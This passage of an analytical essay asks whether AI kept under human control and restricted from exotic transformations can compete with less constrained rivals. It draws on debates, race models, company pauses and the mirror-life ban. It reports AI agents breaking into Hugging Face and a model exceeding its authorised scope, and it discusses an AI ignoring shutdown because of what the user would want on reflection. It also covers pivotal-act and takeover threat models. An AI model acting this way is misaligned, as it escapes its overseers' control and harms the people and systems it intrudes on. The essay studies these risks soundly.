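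### Can an AI obey people and still compete?

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai argued that an AI cannot both respect its user's short-term preferences and compete over the long run. People make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that understands the user's real goals and pursues them with all its ability, especially if unaligned AIs are around to exploit the mistakes. One common mistake would be to reject a subtle strategy because it is hard to understand.

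Christiano replied that he had in mind much broader preferences than those of a user who tells the AI to start a car company because she has heard they are profitable. She might instead ask it to make money and ensure that she stays in control of it, or simply to acquire influence she can use later. The AI would then be free to find the best way to do this.

Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier essays had described much narrower preferences, such as wanting to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An AI that serves narrow preferences is easier to keep safe but less competitive than one that serves broad preferences. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on the narrow meaning of "preferences" when he argued for safety and on the broad one when he argued for competitiveness.

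Christiano said that the narrow designs were only steps in training an AI and were never meant to exceed their overseers' abilities. The AI people finally used would learn from an even smarter system, which would have all the information that unaligned AIs had about which resources were valuable. He used "preferences" to mean what users would want after thinking it through, not whatever they happened to say.

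A further objection was that if an AI serves what it thinks the user would want on reflection, it might decide that she would want it to keep running, and so ignore her when she tries to switch it off. Christiano agreed that serving what someone would want on reflection is different from accepting her corrections. He thought people might want to make an AI always accept correction, as a precaution, even where they would not want this on reflection.

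Wei Dai also asked what would happen if the user failed to realise that some resource was valuable. Christiano answered that if the user and her AI both understood their arguments, and she expected her rivals' resources to prove more useful than her own, her AI would serve her better by going after the same resources. Wei Dai replied with the example of chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that her opponent is gaining better positions, but she can do nothing about it unless she hands every decision to her own program and tells it simply to win. They did not reach agreement.

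Christiano's answer is convincing if the user is willing to let the AI choose every move. It is less convincing if she wants to approve each move herself, because knowing that her opponent has a better plan doesn't help her recognise it. The restriction falls between these cases, like letting a chess program choose its own moves but forbidding it to give up its queen. The program would still beat any human, but it might lose to an equally good program without this limit. Wei Dai's objection therefore applies most strongly if the overseers insist on understanding each plan, and much less if they can trust an AI's answers about results.

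### Competition between values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks a more general question in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He thinks human workers will be hopelessly uncompetitive with advanced AI in almost every job, but that human values might still compete if AI did the work. Just as a security guard can protect someone else's children, an AI could earn money and fight wars for people, then give them the proceeds to spend as they like.

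Even if aligning an AI took no effort, the values it served could put it at a disadvantage. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the usual alignment tax, which comes from the difficulty of giving an AI the right values. For example, an AI that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that is willing to do both. Forbidding an AI from transforming the world beyond human concepts creates the same kind of disadvantage. Better alignment techniques could make the AI follow the rule more reliably, but it would still lack the options the rule forbids.

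Carlsmith also distinguishes two reasons competition might end badly. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so both gain if they can make a credible agreement. Agreement doesn't help in the same way when one side's values give it an advantage it doesn't want to give up. His example is an AI with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. An AI that wanted the galaxy for paperclips would find this as wasteful as people would, and might agree to stop. The locust-like AI has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn resources quickly.

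He admits that the locust is an extreme case that he chose because it defeats the assumption. An AI would need very unusual values to behave like this, and perhaps nobody will ever build one. But the restriction is vulnerable to a much wider range of rivals. An AI that is merely indifferent to whether questions such as "is she alive?" still have answers can outgrow people who follow the rule, even if it doesn't enjoy waste. A paperclip maximiser, a careless company or a reckless government could all be indifferent to that. Unlike the locust, many of these rivals could be open to a deal, because they want other things.

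An audience member suggested that competition might reward goodness, since businesses in a market have to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve those who can pay. If AIs that wanted staples and paperclips owned almost everything, the market would supply those very efficiently. People under the restriction would face the same problem if their share of the world's wealth kept falling, since even a rival that never attacked them could outbid them for land and energy.

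A world of unlimited competition might not be worthless. Carlsmith points out that a successful locust would have to be extremely intelligent, and that consciousness might come with any sufficiently intelligent, self-aware mind. He still thinks such a world could plausibly be very bad, and concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition. Those limits also frighten him, because whoever enforced them would need great power over everyone else.

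### Is defence easier than attack?

Falling behind is less dangerous if the weaker side can defend what it has. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that it could. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Byrnes argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones because attack can be easier than defence, defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act. He doesn't expect better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society to solve the problem. The remaining options he describes are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct.

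The restriction would make the problem of trust worse. Its supporters want AI to stay answerable to people, so they would be especially reluctant to use an AI defender that nobody could overrule. If a plague were spreading and the only quick cure would rebuild part of everyone's brain, a defender that followed the restriction would have to withhold the cure.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives a general reason why attackers have often won. Defenders must protect many points, while an attacker needs to get through only one. If there are 100 points and each has a 99 per cent chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that they all hold is about 37 per cent. AI could help defenders by finding and fixing weaknesses everywhere at once, which might change the balance in some fields. Human bodies would remain difficult to protect, because billions of people share the same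 air and catch the same diseases.

Defence may be easier in space, because the distances are enormous and an attacker has to bring everything with it. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident of this, and their confidence surprises him. A commenter on his talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80 per cent, and concluded that letting locust-like AIs compete freely would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. That figure assumes that people lose everything if attack is easier and nothing otherwise.

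The same commenter described two dangers that would remain. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a change in the structure of empty space spreads at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. If anyone could trigger it, even the owner of a tiny share of the universe could ruin the rest. The other is a race to launch space probes, which would favour those who spent the least time thinking beforehand.

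Such a race would hurt the restricted side even if nobody could capture a defended galaxy, because each galaxy would go to whoever reached it first. Strong defences would protect the rivals' early gains as well as the restricted side's own. In the earlier example, if the restricted side grew half as fast and everything within reach had an owner after 20 years, it would hold about 9 per cent and could not win back the rest.

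## Can agreement, a head start or defence make up for slower growth?

If everyone kept to the restriction, nobody would fall behind, but the world would still lose the benefits of faster growth. Suppose all resources doubled 0.9 times a year instead of once. A group that started with 99 per cent of the total would still have 99 per cent ten years later, but the world would have only half as much as it could have had, because its resources would have doubled nine times instead of ten.

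A worldwide agreement might even increase the loss. If one country forbids an exotic brain operation, its dying patients can travel to another that allows it, but under a worldwide ban they couldn't get the operation anywhere.

### Why competitors cut corners

Such an agreement is hard to reach because each competitor gains by being slightly less careful than the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careless competitors could become in a race to build the first powerful AI.

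In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and chooses complete safety (s = 1), so it scores 0.5. A team with a capability of 1.2 can beat it by cutting its safety to 0.5, which raises its score to 0.7 but creates a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

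Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

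s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

If all the teams know each other's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, again capped at 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by taking enough risk to overtake it. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when μ is 2.

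| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. Knowing the teams' capabilities adds to the danger, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. But if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make a disaster less likely, because the winner will probably be strong enough to win while being cautious.

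Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss the restriction, but one can apply their model to it by letting s stand for how strictly a team follows the rule. Teams then have more reason to cheat than in the original model, where a reckless team may harm itself and so has some reason to be careful. A company that doesn't care whether "is she alive?" still has an answer risks nothing it values by ignoring the rule, so it would choose s = 0.

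A head start can let the leader be more cautious. When teams know each other's capabilities, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1, and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. But the race in the model happens only once, while a restriction that slows growth every year keeps using up the lead. A two-year lead allows only two years of delay in total.

### Restraint among AI companies

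Anthropic's policy on pausing has followed similar logic since February 2026, when the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026 after its own systems misbehaved. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The company then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It halted more training in September after further incidents. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model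 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Agreements with more parties were less binding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, the only one of these steps it could take alone. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States also announced a dialogue with China about advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents.

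All these measures concern how fast companies develop AI and how carefully they check it. None would forbid a well-tested AI from uploading a patient, so they are only indirect evidence about the restriction. They suggest that a company will more readily accept a short halt when its own systems go wrong than years of growing more slowly than its rivals.

Microsoft had already announced limits on the kind of AI it would build. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says the company's new superintelligence team, which he leads, aims to build AI for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, rather than one system that beats people at everything. This AI would have limited autonomy and stay under human control. He expects this approach to deliver almost all the benefits of AI. As an early example, he says a Microsoft system solved 85 per cent of a set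 of very hard diagnostic cases from a medical journal, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most.

Suleyman told a journalist that people would have to give up some capability to stay in control (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). In his essay, he also concedes that less safe models might develop faster and operate more freely. He calls this a collective action problem, which companies and governments would have to solve together.

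These limits differ from the restriction because even a narrow medical AI could design an exotic operation. Suleyman doesn't say how much capability Microsoft would sacrifice, or for how long. The company was trying to catch up in the race at the time, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), so it had no lead to give up. Albergotti suggests the limits suit Microsoft's business because its customers want reliable software more than brilliant software. If he is right, some restraint could pay for itself, but that would not help a company turn down an exotic product its customers badly wanted.

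### Would a plan people can check be too weak?

A company that limits its own AI does nothing to stop others from building a dangerous one. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He argues that if the leaders all hold back, they only postpone this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

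Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a weak, safe AI is no solution either, because building one doesn't prevent a careless rival from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that someone has to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it shows roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

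If people already knew how to carry out a pivotal act, they could do it without AI. The AI must therefore know something they don't, so they can't work out everything its plan would do. An AI whose plans they could fully understand in advance would be weaker than they are at that kind of task. Yudkowsky concludes that people can't check any plan powerful enough to save the world.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agrees that AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, or even months. He also agrees that a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed. But he rejects the idea that safety depends on one decisive act. He thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, by showing people convincingly how dangerous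 unaligned AI is, and by using up the "free energy" that unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

Free energy here means opportunities nobody has taken yet, which might include profitable businesses nobody has started and insecure computers nobody has fixed. Using up these opportunities as a defence would suit people under the restriction, since much of it involves ordinary work. But a restricted AI couldn't use up any opportunity that required an exotic transformation, so those would remain available to a rival.

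Christiano also thinks pivotal acts would be dangerous in themselves. A company able to control everyone's computers could impose any world order it liked, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about ordinary political agreement, though he admits that success would be historically unusual.

Christiano replies, fairly, that in almost every field of research verifying a good idea is much easier than producing one. But researchers often verify an idea by trying it. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who wouldn't understand why the air came out cold because they didn't know the physics. They could still switch the machine on and feel the cold air. Nobody could safely try out a plan to rebuild everyone's brain. Christiano also mentions harmful actions whose effects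 people couldn't recognise for many years.

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that to check a plan, people must trace all its effects with their own knowledge. The restriction concerns only outcomes, so the argument is much weaker against it, at least if ELK were solved. His own example would not break the restriction. Machines that burned every GPU might work in ways nobody understood, but whether the chips had burned and whether anyone had died would still have clear answers.

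His claim that agreements only buy time is also a weaker objection to a temporary ban, which only needs time. If people could learn to judge exotic changes within five years, an agreement that held for ten would be long enough.

### The agreement not to create mirror life

Biologists have come closer to a shared ban on a radically new kind of thing, the mirror bacterium. Many of life's molecules have a handedness, as gloves do. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It could change the living world in ways nobody could predict in detail or undo. It would still not be an exotic transformation in the strict sense, because people could say plainly whether it was alive.

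In December 2024, 38 scientists called on everyone not to create mirror bacteria, although some had long hoped to do so. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that immune systems would often fail to respond to these bacteria, and that many natural predators could not consume them. The scientists can't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

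They do not think defence would work. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could deploy them across the whole living world. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium that needed a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could then fairly easily remove that dependence.

The 38 scientists also describe what people would give up. Mirror bacteria could help make mirror molecules, which might work as long-lasting drugs, and the bacteria themselves might one day be used as treatments. But chemists can make the molecules in other ways, and there are alternatives to the living treatments, so Adamala and colleagues consider the benefits too small to justify the risk. They would allow work on individual mirror molecules and much research on synthetic cells to continue.

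They would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. Scientists could look for some of that evidence by studying how mirror molecules affect the immune system, without building a mirror bacterium. Their proposal is a good model for a temporary ban because people can learn at least some of what they need to know without breaking it. By contrast, research may never settle whether an upload is the same person as the original.

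By the first half of 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had joined a similar statement. In Think Global Health, members of the original group reported that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a report by the research organisation RAND, says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. They may have given it up since.

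In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for several kinds of research that could make germs more dangerous. A footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). Violators can lose access to federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

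A funding ban does not outlaw privately funded work. The US government wants a new law to cover such work, but Congress would have to approve it, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy. No government had yet passed a law against creating mirror life, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

A broad rule can stop ordinary work. The same article reports that forty projects the government suspended in 2025 over possible dangers were still on hold, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules on dangerous research, said the new policy could prove too loose or too strict.

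Mirror life is also easier to give up than most exotic transformations. The Congressional Research Service (2025) listed only two US federal grants for work towards mirror cells, both awarded in 2019 and worth nearly $4 million together. Even Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have defended risky research on viruses, concluded in 2026 that creating mirror organisms would fail their test for dangerous experiments (Wain-Hobson, 2026, *More tedium to call out*). Any country that created mirror bacteria would endanger itself along with everyone else. Uploading, by contrast, might give its users much longer lives and its owners a large economic advantage, without obviously harming either. Mirror life therefore shows that people can agree to forbid something before it exists when almost everyone expects to lose by it, but it is much weaker evidence that they could forbid something many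 people want.

### What could inspectors see?

Countries are unlikely to keep an agreement for long if they can't tell whether others are keeping it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends openness and early cooperation with China, because the materials and skills needed to create mirror life are available worldwide and secrecy would not contain them. The report also warns that there are few reliable early signs that someone is trying to build a mirror organism.

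Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks and short strands of mirror DNA and RNA. This could work because a mirror bacterium needs unusual ingredients, though a laboratory might learn to make its own. Many exotic projects would not need such unusual supplies. The table gives rough guesses based on what each project would involve.

| Project | What outsiders could probably see | What could stay hidden |
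|---|---|---|
| Dismantling a planet to build solar collectors | The missing planet and the swarm around the Sun | What the energy is for |
| Running billions of digital minds | Large data centres and their use of power | Whether the programs are minds |
| Uploading one person | Perhaps the purchase of a brain scanner | The upload, on an ordinary-looking computer |
| Replacing much of a patient's brain in one operation | Changes in a later brain scan, if she agrees to one | The operation itself |
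| Making exotic products in a molecular factory | Raw materials going in and goods coming out | Products that never leave the building |

The largest projects are easiest to see, but inspectors must also work out whether they are exotic. A data centre that runs digital minds may look just like one that forecasts the weather. A treaty could forbid something more concrete, such as running a complete model of a human brain. That would give inspectors something definite to check for, but it would not cover digital minds that weren't copied from a human brain.

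A solution to ELK would help here too. Inspectors could ask a rival's AI whether a data centre was running copies of human brains and get an honest answer. But the rival would have to let them in, and they would need to be sure they were questioning the AI that ran the data centre. Even then, an inspection might not settle whether new digital minds were people.

Inspections might also make the race more dangerous, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model often take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. An agreement only requires each team to know whether the others are following the rule. Independent inspectors could report that and keep everything else confidential, although a company that saw its rivals pass might still guess a good deal about their progress.

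Penalties would have to make up for the cheating that inspectors missed. Suppose a government would gain G from a secret exotic project, but would lose that gain and pay a penalty F if inspectors caught it. If they catch a share q of cheats, cheating pays on average when

(1 − q) × G > q × F

A penalty equal to the gain removes the incentive to cheat if inspectors catch half of all cheats, but the penalty must be nine times the gain if they catch only one in ten. Nobody could impose such a penalty on a cheat who had already outgrown everyone else, so inspectors would have to find a forbidden project early.

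Early detection is impossible across interstellar distances. If settlers begin an exotic project around a star 100 light years away, people on Earth won't see any sign of it for a century, and any response will take at least another century to arrive. To enforce the global version that far away, people would have to make sure before launch that the settlers and their machines would keep the rule.
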